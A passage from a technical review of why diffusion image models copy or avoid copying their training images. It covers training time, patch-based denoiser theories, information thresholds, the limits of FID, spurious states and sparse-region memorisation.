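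The proportionality also describes a training set in which every image appears once. Because the loss is averaged over the training set, an image that appears k times contributes k/N of the loss, so a network should learn to copy it k times sooner. In a set of two billion, an image repeated 1,000 times would be copied about as soon as an image that appears once in a set of two million. This fits the finding in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that Stable Diffusion copied heavily duplicated images, but it does not explain why Imagen copied images that appeared only once.

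A model may also retain traces of its training data before it starts copying, as Sesmat and colleagues' piano model did. Urfin and colleagues, who measured the window in 2025, now caution that early stopping may not be enough to prevent memorisation.

Training time is still the best available explanation for why networks with ample capacity do not copy most of their training images. It explains much less about what they learn instead, which Marion and Wu want researchers to study next. In Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues' theory, a very wide network that stops training at the ideal moment generates samples that follow a bell curve. A U-Net that stops before it copies can generate convincing new faces, so something other than timing must explain the difference.

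## Whether network architecture holds back memorisation

A U-Net's structure may explain why it can generate convincing faces before it starts to copy its training images, because convolutional layers make some functions easy to learn and others hard. Several researchers argue that this steers training away from the empirically optimal denoiser, even when the network has enough parameters to represent it.

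### Wave-like patterns that follow edges

Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for such a preference in the denoiser's Jacobian, the table of how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel. They removed every additive constant from their networks, so that the output is exactly the Jacobian multiplied by the noisy image z. The Jacobian is also nearly symmetric, which lets us write the output as

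D(z) = Σₖ fₖ · (z·eₖ) · eₖ

Each eₖ is a pattern of pixels, z·eₖ is the amount of that pattern in the noisy image, and fₖ is the fraction of it that the network keeps. The network's patterns and fractions depend on the noisy image it receives. The best linear denoiser also keeps a fraction of each of its patterns, but it uses the same patterns and fractions for every image.

A good denoiser has to keep few patterns, because each one it keeps lets some noise through. The ideal denoiser's average squared error is σ² times the sum of the fractions it keeps of each pattern. At σ = 0.04, the error is 0.008 if it keeps only five patterns in full, and 10.24 if it keeps all 6,400 patterns of an 80-by-80 image.

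In a U-Net trained on 100,000 portraits, the patterns looked like waves running along the outlines of the face and across its smooth areas. The waves were finer in the patterns that the network kept less of. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis, but they do not define this class of patterns mathematically. They suggest that the waves come from the convolutions, which act naturally on sine waves, and that the ReLU units bend the waves to fit the edges.

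Such waves might simply be the best way to describe faces, whatever network learns them. To find out, the researchers trained networks on artificial images for which the best patterns are known. For images made of smooth regions with smooth edges, waves that follow the edges are close to optimal. In theory, the error should then fall with the noise at a rate that depends on the level of smoothness. For one such level, halving σ should divide the squared error by about three. The networks came close to the predicted rates.

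The result was different for pictures of a single disc, which vary in only five ways: the disc's horizontal position, vertical position and size, and the brightness of the disc and of the background. When the noise is low, the best denoiser keeps five patterns, one for each of these, and discards everything else. The network kept these five patterns as well as waves around the edge of the disc and across the background. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise fell, which explains the network's shortfall on these pictures mentioned earlier. The waves are not needed to denoise the disc pictures, so the tendency to keep them must come from the network or its training.

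A further test rearranged the pixels of every portrait in the same random order. The rearrangement is reversible, so it loses no information. Yet the U-Net denoised the scrambled faces substantially worse than ordinary ones, so its success depends on related pixels being close together.

A preference for waves works against copying. Near a training image at low noise, the copying denoiser returns that image whatever the details of the noisy point, so all its fractions are close to zero. A network that tends to keep many smooth patterns would have to lose this tendency before it could copy. However, the preference cannot be very strong, because the same U-Net copied its training images when it was trained on 100 or fewer.

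A preference for wave-like patterns cannot explain generalisation in every architecture. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found more evidence of these patterns in convolutional U-Nets, but transformers, which also generate new images, do not appear to favour them.

### Matching patches instead of whole images

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, replaced the trained network with an explicit formula for the denoiser that has the lowest training loss among all those with two properties of convolutional networks, locality and translation equivariance. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy image around it. Translation equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

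The answer resembles the copying denoiser, but it compares patches instead of whole images. For a pixel p surrounded by the noisy patch z_p, the estimate is

D(z, σ) at p = Σ w · (centre pixel of training patch q), with w proportional to exp(−‖z_p − q‖²/2σ²)

The sum runs over every patch q of every training image. If we assume locality alone, it includes only patches from the same position as p. Equivariance alone produces little novelty, because the model then outputs shifted copies of whole training images.

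The patch model is a formula with no trained weights, and it uses the complete training set at every pixel. It can still produce new images because its estimate for each pixel does not depend on the noisy image outside that pixel's patch. The low-rank denoiser of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, cannot copy because it lacks the capacity to store the examples.

Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of two images, one entirely black and one entirely white. Give black pixels the value −1 and white pixels +1. The weighted average at a pixel then works out as

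tanh(S/σ²)

where S is the sum of the noisy values in that pixel's patch. If the patch is the whole image, every pixel has the same S, so they all turn black or all turn white. With patches of 3 by 3, S differs from pixel to pixel, and distant parts of the image can take different colours.

When sampling finishes, each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. Vertical stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule, because a pixel in such a stripe shares its colour with six of the nine pixels in its patch, counting itself. In an image 32 pixels wide, we can divide the columns into 16 pairs of neighbours and colour each pair black or white. If the edges wrap around, all 65,536 results obey the rule, and only two of them are training images.

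Kamb and Ganguli prove that for photographs, if sampling converges, each pixel ends with exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic. Each small piece closely resembles part of a training image, but the arrangement can be new.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to models that generate discrete symbols, where the distance between two patches is the number of positions where their symbols differ. With two possible symbols, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible 32-by-32 grids but only 512 possible 3-by-3 patches, so a training set can cover the patches far more easily than the grids.

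### How well patches predict trained networks

The formula needs a patch width for each noise level. Kamb and Ganguli calibrated these widths against trained networks. The best width was large at the start of sampling and less than about five pixels near the end.

They then gave the patch model and the networks the same starting noise and compared the finished images using r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. They tested U-Nets and ResNets, a simpler kind of convolutional network, on handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and small CelebA portraits. With the better-fitting version of the patch model, the median r² ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, so a formula with no trained weights predicted most of what each network generated.

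The networks sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the patch model produced the same errors from the same noise. When patches are only a few pixels wide, the model estimates each pixel without any information about how many legs are forming elsewhere in the picture.

The edges of the image also matter. Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros, so a patch that contains some of these zeros reveals roughly where it is. When Kamb and Ganguli made the edges wrap around, both the ResNet and the patch model produced textures instead of recognisable digits. The version of the patch model that takes patches only from the same position gave the best predictions for the U-Net trained on CelebA portraits. This makes sense because eyes and mouths are in similar places in every picture.

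The match was weaker for a U-Net with self-attention, which combines information from across the whole image. On CIFAR-10, the patch model's median r² for this network was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying denoiser. The network often generated a coherent object where the patch model produced a jumble with similar colours and shapes. Most modern image generators use attention, so the patch model leaves out something they need to make a sensible picture.

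### Local behaviour in transformers

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, independently reached a similar model by measuring where networks depart from the copying denoiser. They used two U-Nets and two transformers trained on CIFAR-10. On noisy training images, all four networks stayed close to the copying denoiser at noise levels below about 0.3 and above about 10. Between those levels they departed from it substantially and in similar ways, with the largest departures around 3.

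They also measured how strongly each output pixel of one of the U-Nets responded to each input pixel. Half the total response came from a 13-by-13 square around the output pixel at a noise level of 30, and from a 3-by-3 square at 0.03. The other three networks gave consistent results, even though a transformer's attention layers can connect any two parts of the image.

A local denoiser can match the copying denoiser on noisy training images at low noise because a small patch is often enough to identify the image it came from. Suppose two 3-by-3 colour patches differ by 0.5 in each of their 27 numbers. The squared distance between them is then 6.75, and at σ = 0.1 the wrong patch has a relative weight of about e⁻³³⁸. Plain patches of sky are much harder to tell apart, but confusing them hardly changes the denoised pixel. At low noise, using information from outside the patch therefore barely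 lowers a network's training loss.

During sampling, unlike in training, the network's inputs are usually not noisy versions of training images. Niedoba and colleagues found that, for these inputs, patch-based estimates matched the network's output more closely than the copying denoiser did at every noise level below 3. A local network can therefore have a training loss close to the minimum at low noise and still generate something new. But at intermediate noise levels, where small patches no longer identify the image, the loss favours copying.

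Niedoba and colleagues generated whole images by estimating every patch separately and averaging the estimates where patches overlapped. They used the SSCD similarity score to compare these images with the networks' images from the same starting noise. The patch-based images averaged 0.55, while the copying denoiser and the single Gaussian each scored 0.34. The patch-based images had the same general content as the networks' images, such as a brown-haired person against a blue background, but had visible flaws because small errors built up during sampling.

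### Whether locality comes from the images

If transformers behave locally too, convolution cannot be the only cause of local behaviour. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that it comes from the photographs. They start from the best linear denoiser, which is local even though it assumes nothing about which pixels are neighbours.

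Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. When the noise variance σ² is 1, the best linear estimate of one pixel gives a weight of 0.37 to its own noisy value and 0.28 to its neighbour's. At σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. Averaging over related pixels helps to cancel the noise when it is high, but as the noise falls, the pixel's own value becomes nearly enough. In varied photographs, the most closely related pixels are usually neighbours, so the useful region is a patch that shrinks with the noise.

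On CIFAR-10, the regions that influenced an output pixel in a U-Net and a transformer looked much like those of the linear denoiser. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred portraits, the regions had more complicated shapes that depended on the pixel's position. They could connect distant but related parts of a face, such as the two eyes.

Lukoianov and colleagues then changed the statistics by adding a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour. Pixels anywhere in the letter therefore shared information about its colour. A U-Net trained on these images developed a W-shaped region of influence once the noise was low enough, so convolution had not confined that region to compact patches.

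The researchers also built a new patch model. For each output pixel, it compares only the input pixels that the linear denoiser would use, so it doesn't require measuring a trained network first. They tested it against a U-Net without self-attention. The table gives the r² between each model's images and the U-Net's images from the same starting noise. The square patches come from Kamb and Ganguli, and the patches shaped by a network's sensitivity come from Niedoba and colleagues.

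| Model | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Best linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Square patches | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Patches shaped by a network's sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Pixels chosen from image statistics | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net with a different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The new model matched the trained U-Net better than any other formula did on all three datasets. The linear denoiser beat both earlier patch models on portraits and digits, which suggests that much of the patch models' success came from the simple statistics the linear denoiser uses. But a second trained U-Net matched the first far better than any formula did, especially on digits, so the U-Nets had learned a great deal that none of the formulas includes.

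The square-patch model reached an r² of only 0.30 on CIFAR-10 here, compared with about 0.90 in Kamb and Ganguli's tests. The two groups used different networks and sampling settings, and it is unclear which difference matters most. A high r² for one small network is therefore weak evidence about another.

In their revised abstract of October 2025, Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that architectures affect image quality but that "their primary role is to capture locality patterns inherent in the data". The experiment with the letter W is good evidence that the training images determine which pixels a network uses. But it does not explain why the network avoids copying, because the copying denoiser fits the same images, with the same correlations, and depends on every pixel. Something else must make a trained network resemble the linear denoiser more than the copying one.

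Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment with scrambled portraits suggests that architecture is part of what holds back memorisation. Rearranging the pixels also rearranges their correlations, so the best linear denoiser and the copying denoiser remove noise exactly as well as before, but the U-Net did worse. Image statistics may determine which pixels are useful, while the architecture affects how easily the network learns to use them.

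Levine and Weiss reject both locality and image statistics as sufficient explanations. They trained slightly different U-Nets on the same 1,000 CelebA portraits and generated images from the same starting noise. The standard network, which shrinks the image three times, generated fairly realistic new faces. A network with a fourth shrinking step, which lets each output pixel depend on a larger area, mostly copied its training images. A network with only two produced badly distorted faces. When they kept three steps but used fewer channels, the faces became blurred, although each pixel could still depend on the same area.

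Results also varied among the networks without any convolution. A fully connected network with 1,000 units in its hidden layers copied the portraits, but networks with 500 or 100 units generated new images with less detail. A network therefore does not need locality to generate new images. These experiments all trained for a fixed 500 passes through one small dataset. An extra shrinking step also usually adds parameters and may change how quickly a network memorises, so the results do not isolate the effect of the area's size.

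### How much a patch can reveal

All these patch models are weighted averages of training images. They differ mainly in how they compare a noisy image with the training set. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) puts them into a single framework. In July 2026, Hunt and colleagues used a similarly general model to calculate when such a denoiser memorises.

Think of each pixel's estimate as the result of a guessing game. Before we examine the noisy patch, any of the N training images could have produced it. The patch makes some of them much more likely than others. Mutual information, written I, measures how much the patch reveals about the original image on average. We can measure it in nats, where each nat divides the number of plausible candidates by e, or about 2.7. The remaining uncertainty, also in nats, is

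ln N − I if I is less than ln N, and 0 otherwise

For 50,000 training images, ln N is about 10.8. If a patch carries 8 nats of information, about 17 images remain plausible, and the estimate blends their pixels. At 10.8 nats or more, only one image remains, and the estimate is that image's pixel. Hunt and colleagues prove that this threshold is exact when the training set and the patch are both very large, under a mild condition on the probabilities. When they are smaller, the shift from blending to copying is gradual.

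The simplest example has independent pixels that each follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. A patch of k pixels then carries

I = (k/2) · ln(1 + s²/σ²)

When σ equals s, each pixel contributes about 0.35 nats. A 5-by-5 patch carries 8.7 nats, so about 5,800 training images are enough to avoid memorisation. A whole 32-by-32 image carries 355 nats, so the number needed has 155 digits. Restricting each estimate to a patch removes the curse of dimensionality here.

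With N fixed at 50,000, the largest patch a model can use without memorising depends on the noise level. When σ equals s, the limit is about 31 pixels, which is between 5 by 5 and 6 by 6. At three times that noise level it is about 14 by 14, and at a third of it about 3 by 3. A model that generalises throughout sampling must therefore use smaller patches as the noise falls, and researchers have measured the same shrinkage in trained networks. Neighbouring pixels in photographs partly repeat one another, so a patch carries less information and can be somewhat larger.

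Hunt and colleagues checked the threshold on 5-by-5 patches from CIFAR-10 and CelebA, using between 256 and 16,384 training images. They computed how much uncertainty remained at each noise level. As the noise fell, the information in the patch rose and then levelled off at ln N, as predicted. For photographs they could calculate only an upper bound on I, so artificial data gave a stricter test of the threshold's exact position.

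The patch that removes noise best is usually close to the critical size. In one test at σ = 1, a 7-by-7 patch worked best. A 5-by-5 patch gave poor results on both a training image and a new one because it left out useful information. A 15-by-15 patch restored the training image perfectly but did badly on the new one.

This helps settle part of the dispute about locality. As Lukoianov and colleagues argue, the correlations in the images determine how large a patch must be to remove noise well. The size of the training set determines how large the patch can be before the model memorises. In photographs, both limits grow roughly in proportion to the noise level. A patch can therefore be large enough to remove noise well and small enough to avoid memorisation at every stage of sampling, without an enormous dataset.

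Hunt and colleagues use "memorisation" in a narrower sense than generating near-copies, because their threshold applies to each pixel separately. Above the threshold, the estimate for each pixel comes from a single training image, but estimates for distant pixels can come from different images. Kamb and Ganguli's mosaics form this way. A patch model can therefore cross the threshold late in sampling and still output a picture that is not in the training set.

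### What keeps a network local

The patch model can account for both generalisation and memorisation, which the low-rank theory cannot. With small patches it makes mosaics, and when the patch covers the whole image, it becomes exactly the copying denoiser. But a researcher sets the patch size, and most of the networks that these papers study have no such limit. The deepest layers of a standard U-Net combine information from the whole image, and so does every attention layer in a transformer. The theory therefore has to assume that a network relies mainly on a patch even when it could use the whole image, and why it does so is what we most want to explain.

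Training time is probably part of the answer. Hunt and colleagues' patch model predicts U-Nets and transformers best early in training and less well later. These U-Nets had self-attention, so both architectures behaved locally early in training even though neither was structurally limited to local information. The later decline could mean that the networks were learning how distant parts of an image fit together, as the coherent objects from Kamb and Ganguli's attention network suggest, or that they were starting to memorise. The r² score alone cannot show which.

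Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out learning dynamics and any effect of architecture beyond restricting the information a network can use. For instance, the theory cannot represent a preference for linear functions. It also has no training steps, whereas a real network can go from generating new images to copying its training images while its architecture and training set stay the same. The two accounts could be connected by supposing that the effective patch widens during training. If it does, a network should become more sensitive to distant pixels as it begins to copy.

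Even then, the size of the training set plays very different roles in the two accounts. Doubling N raises the information threshold by only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, which in the independent-pixel example allows two more pixels in a patch when σ equals s. Bonnaire and colleagues found in their experiments that doubling N doubled the training time before copying began. A theory that combined the two accounts would have to explain why a network takes twice as long to use so little extra information.

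## Whether avoiding copies means having learned the distribution

Marion and Wu's definition of generalisation requires both novelty and fidelity. A network that avoids copying produces novel samples, but they may lack fidelity. Patch mosaics of trousers with three legs, for example, are new but obviously wrong. A model whose images look right is much harder to judge, partly because the usual measures of image quality barely change when a model copies.

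### Why standard measures miss copying

The most common of these measures is FID, and *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that it does not compare the two distributions directly. A trained network first turns every image into a list of features. FID then fits one bell curve to the features of the real images and another to those of the generated images, and measures how far apart the two curves are. For a single feature with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

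(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

If the feature is the number itself, a model that only outputs the earlier training examples, −1 and +1, equally often would get a perfect score of zero. Its outputs would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same as the standard normal distribution the examples came from.

The sliced Wasserstein distance does not assume that the data follow a bell curve. It projects both sets of images onto many different directions, sorts the values along each, and averages the differences between the sorted values. It would detect the model that outputs only −1 and +1, but it is much less useful when the training set is large.

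Marion and Wu tracked both measures while a U-Net with 92 million parameters trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. At each stage they compared the generated images with the training images and with separate test images. One might expect a copying model to be much closer to its training images. But the two distances stayed almost equal throughout, even as the network went from making new images to making near-copies. The reason is the triangle inequality:

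|distance(generated, training) − distance(generated, test)| ≤ distance(training, test)

The distance on the right is small because the training and test images come from the same source. If it is 2, a model that reproduces the training set perfectly is at distance 0 from the training set and at most 2 from the test set. (For FID, the inequality applies to its square root.) A model that only copies its training images can therefore still score well on test images.

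The denoising loss on test images does reveal memorisation, but Marion and Wu note that it correlates poorly with how good the images look, which is why practitioners prefer FID. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes another option, which splits the score into precision and recall. Both rely on estimates of the regions of feature space that the real and generated images occupy. Precision measures how many generated images fall within the real region, and recall measures how much of the real region the generated images cover. Copies of training images would still score well on precision. Marion and Wu consider these measures a partial answer without formal guarantees. *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance* (2025) also concludes that the usual measures were not designed to test generalisation,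 and proposes a new one that it proves is a true distance between distributions.

### Distances that fall, rise and fall again

Before running their experiment, Marion and Wu predicted that both distances would fall with the training loss, then rise once the network began to memorise. Instead, as mentioned earlier, the distances fell, rose and fell again.

The distances to the training and test sets rose and fell together. Ordinary overfitting would have separated them, so the double descent known from supervised learning does not explain this pattern, although it looks similar. Marion and Wu suspected that the network might learn to remove different levels of noise at different speeds, but they found no meaningful pattern when they split the loss by noise level. They also noticed the same rise and fall in the FID curves that Bonnaire and colleagues had published for 1,024 portraits, so it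 is not limited to one set of experiments.

The second fall is hard to interpret without a separate test for copies. Better images would bring the distances down, but so would memorisation.

### Favouring the training data without copying it

Kaiser and Kollmann use the term structural memorisation for a systematic difference in how a model treats training data and unseen data, whether or not any of its samples is a copy. They measure it at each noise level by the relative gap

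G(σ) = (error on unseen images − error on training images) / error on training images

In the two-example case at σ = 0.5, the copying denoiser had an error of 0.069 on its training data and 0.43 on new data, so its gap was about 5. The linear denoiser had the same error on both, so its gap was 0. Real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell between these extremes. Their gap grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets, and was widest at intermediate noise levels, as Sesmat and colleagues found for piano recordings.

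Kaiser and Kollmann explain this pattern with training points and unseen points that alternate around a circle. They take the copying denoiser and blur each training point into a bell curve of width δ to represent a real network's errors. At high noise, this denoiser returns roughly the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every point. When σ is much smaller than δ, it returns roughly the noisy point it received, so its error is the noise itself for both kinds of point. At noise levels in between, it pulls noisy points towards the nearest training point, which lowers the error for training points and raises it for unseen ones. Increasing δ or the number of training points narrows this gap in error.

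They also looked for this preference during sampling. They took half-finished images from an ImageNet model, had the network estimate the clean image in one step, and compared each estimate with its 20 nearest training images and its 20 nearest unseen images of the same class. The estimates were on average closer to the training images. With longer training they came closer to both sets, but the preference for the training set grew. Larger models showed the same trend. A model's output can therefore become more faithful to unseen photographs while depending more on the particular photographs it trained on.

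Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, found a similar bias in finished images. They trained the same network on two separate datasets and compared how close the generated images were to each other with how close they were to the training data. For part of training, the generated images were already abnormally close to the training data while the error on new data was still falling. The researchers attribute this to finer features, which networks learn after the coarse structure and which depend increasingly on individual examples. If the training data are private, stopping training when the error on new data is lowest may therefore be too late.

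### Samples that are neither copies nor fresh draws

Theories of memory offer another way to describe these states. An associative memory recovers a stored pattern from a damaged version. In the Hopfield network, the classic example from 1982, an energy function has a low point at each stored pattern, and the network recalls a pattern by moving downhill to it. The starting points that lead to the same low point form its basin of attraction. If the network has to store too many patterns, it develops extra low points that match none of them, which physicists call spurious states.

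Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, a doctoral thesis, applies this theory to diffusion models. For the copying denoiser, the energy at noise level σ is

E(z) = −2σ² · log Σᵢ exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

Up to a constant, this function is −2σ² times the log density of the noisy training data, so following the score decreases it. It is also the energy of a modern associative memory whose stored patterns are the training images.

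With −1 and +1 as the training examples, this energy has a single low point at zero when σ is 1 or more. Zero is not a training example, so it is a simple spurious state. When σ drops below 1, a separate low point for each example replaces it. A spurious state that remains at the end of sampling must therefore arise because the trained network differs from the copying denoiser.

Pham looked for such states in diffusion models trained on handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and pictures of churches, with 38 training set sizes for each. He drew four times as many samples from each model as it had training images. He classed a sample as memorised if it was very close to a training image, as spurious if it was very close only to other samples, and as generalised if it had no close match in either set. As the training sets grew, memorised samples became rarer and generalised ones more common.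 Spurious samples were most common at intermediate sizes. One was a shirt with a single sleeve, which the model generated repeatedly although its training shirts had two sleeves or none.

A spurious sample passes any test that only looks for copies of training images. But the model generates it repeatedly, and independent draws from a continuous distribution almost never repeat, so it is not a fresh draw from the underlying distribution. Near the transition, a falling copying rate therefore makes a model seem to have learned more than it has.

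Pham also measured how much noise he could add to a finished sample and still have the sampler return to it. Memorised samples had the largest basins of attraction, spurious ones had smaller basins, and generalised ones had almost none. This is consistent with a generalising model having a continuous valley of equally good images instead of separate pits. When trained on points from a circle, the model stored two points as separate pits, formed its first spurious states with nine, and had a nearly level valley around the circle with 1,000.

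The classification depends on thresholds that Pham chose from histograms, and doubling the number of samples revealed more spurious samples. For Stable Diffusion, he had only hand-picked examples, including a room whose rug and curtains differed from those in the training picture. The thesis describes spurious states as marking the onset of generalisation but does not prove that they cause it.

In text diffusion models, the basins around training passages shrank as the training set grew, while those around unseen passages expanded. With enough data, the models restored damaged test sentences as reliably as training ones. Within one sentence, a model's predictions could be almost certain for some words and uncertain for others.

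### Why copying is concentrated in sparse regions

A single model can copy some images and invent others because its training data do not cover every kind of image equally well. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, start from the probability p that a randomly drawn example lands within a certain distance of a given point. The chance that none of N training examples lands there is

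(1 − p)^N

With 10,000 training examples and p equal to 1 in 1,000, we expect ten neighbours, and the chance of having none is less than 1 in 20,000. If p is 1 in 100,000, the chance of having none is about 90 per cent, so the best-fit denoiser usually has nothing nearby to blend a training image with in such a sparse region. Merger and Goldt prove that the transition is sharp in the limit of very high dimension: the copying denoiser, stopped at a fixed noise level, blends examples where p is well above 1/N and isolates them where p is well below it.

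They tested this on U-Nets trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They measured how isolated each training image was by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. The more isolated an image was, the more often the generated images nearest to it counted as copies under the distance-ratio test. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first in dense regions and last in sparse ones. The change was gradual, whereas in the theory it is sharp.

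The distance ratio itself favours isolated images, because their second-nearest neighbour is farther away. Merger and Goldt checked for this by running the same calculation on real test images and found almost no trend, which shows that the layout of the data alone does not produce the effect. But a generated image at the same distance from its source would still count as a copy more readily in a sparse region, so the ratio may exaggerate the difference.

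The pattern also held for whole categories. The networks copied pictures of aeroplanes and ships less than pictures of cars and lorries. The aeroplane and ship pictures resemble one another more, probably because so many have blue backgrounds. Portraits with hats are more varied than those without, and the networks copied them more. Gu and colleagues had found that the variety of a dataset hardly changed how many images a network could copy. The findings are compatible, since variety may affect which images a network copies more than it affects how many.

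In the theory, examples in dense regions are copied less, provided that training examples are independent draws from the underlying distribution. Duplicates are not independent draws, so the extra copying they cause does not contradict the theory. A hundred copies of one photograph make a region dense without adding the many different neighbours that prevent copying.

If Merger and Goldt are right, a model is least likely to have learned the underlying distribution for unusual images, where it has the fewest examples. A low copying rate averaged over all samples would hide this.

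### Which noise levels push a model to copy

Rare images also bear on whether a good model has to memorise. Suppose a training set of 10,000 pictures contains one heron. Herons might make up one picture in 10,000 in the underlying distribution, or one in a million, and one example isn't enough to tell which. If they make up one in a million, ignoring the heron barely affects the model's performance. But if there are 1,000 such categories, each making up one picture in 10,000, they account for a tenth of all new pictures, and a model that fits none of its single examples will do badly on that tenth. Vitaly Feldman used this argument to show that the best classifiers must sometimes memorise.

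*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) extends it to diffusion models and finds that it depends on the noise level. An image of a heron is distinct from those of other birds when there is little noise, but enough noise makes it indistinguishable from an egret or a stork. Rare categories then merge into larger ones with many examples, and the model loses little by not memorising the heron. Memorising therefore helps mainly at low noise, when the sampler adds fine detail, rather than at high noise, when it settles the overall layout.

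Shah and colleagues built a training method on this idea. Below a chosen noise level, the network trains on clean images as usual. Above it, the network learns only from one noisy version of each image, made before training starts. The network may memorise these noisy versions, but they do not contain enough information to recover the clean images exactly.

With 1,000 portraits from FFHQ, the new method cut the share of samples above the strictest similarity threshold from 33.9 to 7.5 per cent and slightly improved FID, from 12.3 to 11.3. So at least some of the copying in ordinary training contributes nothing to image quality. With 3,000 portraits, the ordinary method made few such copies, and the new method hardly changed either figure. Used alone, it also had little effect on Stable Diffusion, because a caption can identify a training image at any noise level. Shah and colleagues offer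 no privacy guarantee and no complete analysis of their method.

Dodson and colleagues conclude instead that copying arises at medium noise levels. They study where memorising makes the sampler end at a training image, whereas Shah and colleagues study where a model needs to memorise to keep its error low. At very high noise, the copying denoiser is close to a linear one and does little harm. At very low noise, the sampler can change only the details of the picture. Medium noise levels therefore determine whether the sampler copies a training image or produces a new one. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with 300 portraits, the cut-offs that worked lay between noise levels of 0.4 and 4, so their "high noise" includes much of this middle range.

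### Learning the shape before the density

A model might know which images are possible without knowing how common each kind is. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, argue that diffusion models learn the first of these much sooner. They assume that the data lie on a smooth curved surface of intrinsic dimension d. An approximation from earlier work describes the ideal denoiser close to this surface at low noise:

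D(z, σ) ≈ π(z) + σ² · (g + c)

Here π(z) is the point on the surface nearest to z, g is the slope of the log density along the surface, and c depends on how the surface curves. If σ is 0.1 and g has length 1, the density moves the estimate by only 0.01. A denoiser that ignored the density and returned the nearest point on the surface would be almost as accurate.

Shen and colleagues therefore assume that the network learns an accurate score at high noise, where a finite sample is good enough, and only a coarse one at low noise. The sampler then produces roughly the result of blurring the underlying distribution and moving each point to the nearest place on the surface. The samples lie on or near the surface, but the blurring changes how they are spread along it. In their experiments, the learned score pointed towards the surface early in training, and memorisation came later.

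They measure success by coverage. A model covers the data at resolution δ if every patch of the surface with radius δ receives at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. A model that only copies leaves gaps with a radius of about N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training examples. For the coarse score, Shen and colleagues prove coverage at a resolution of about

N^(−β/4d)

where β measures the smoothness of the surface. Leaving out constants and logarithms, 100,000 examples on a ten-dimensional surface leave gaps of about 0.32, while a surface with β = 8 gives a resolution of 0.1. The improvement requires β to be greater than 4, and nobody knows whether photographs meet this condition.

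This result supports the view that diffusion models can generalise from modest datasets, since a network can produce new and plausible images with far less data than it would need to learn the full distribution. The result also supports the sceptics, because coverage is a weak requirement. If the fixed fraction is a tenth, a kind of image that makes up 10 per cent of the data could make up 1 per cent of the output and still count as covered. A person looking at generated faces can judge whether each one is plausible, but not whether the model makes each kind of face as often as it should. Even if separately trained networks agree, they could share the same wrong proportions.

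The theorem assumes that the density never falls below some minimum on the surface, which rules out the very sparse regions where Merger and Goldt expect copying to persist. It also restricts the low-noise score to functions that point towards a smooth surface of dimension d through the training examples. This excludes the copying denoiser, which points towards isolated examples. Shen and colleagues call this restriction arguably the most important in their framework. Like Wang and colleagues in their low-rank theory, they can show what a network learns if it stays within the restriction, but not why an over-parameterised U-Net would stay within it.
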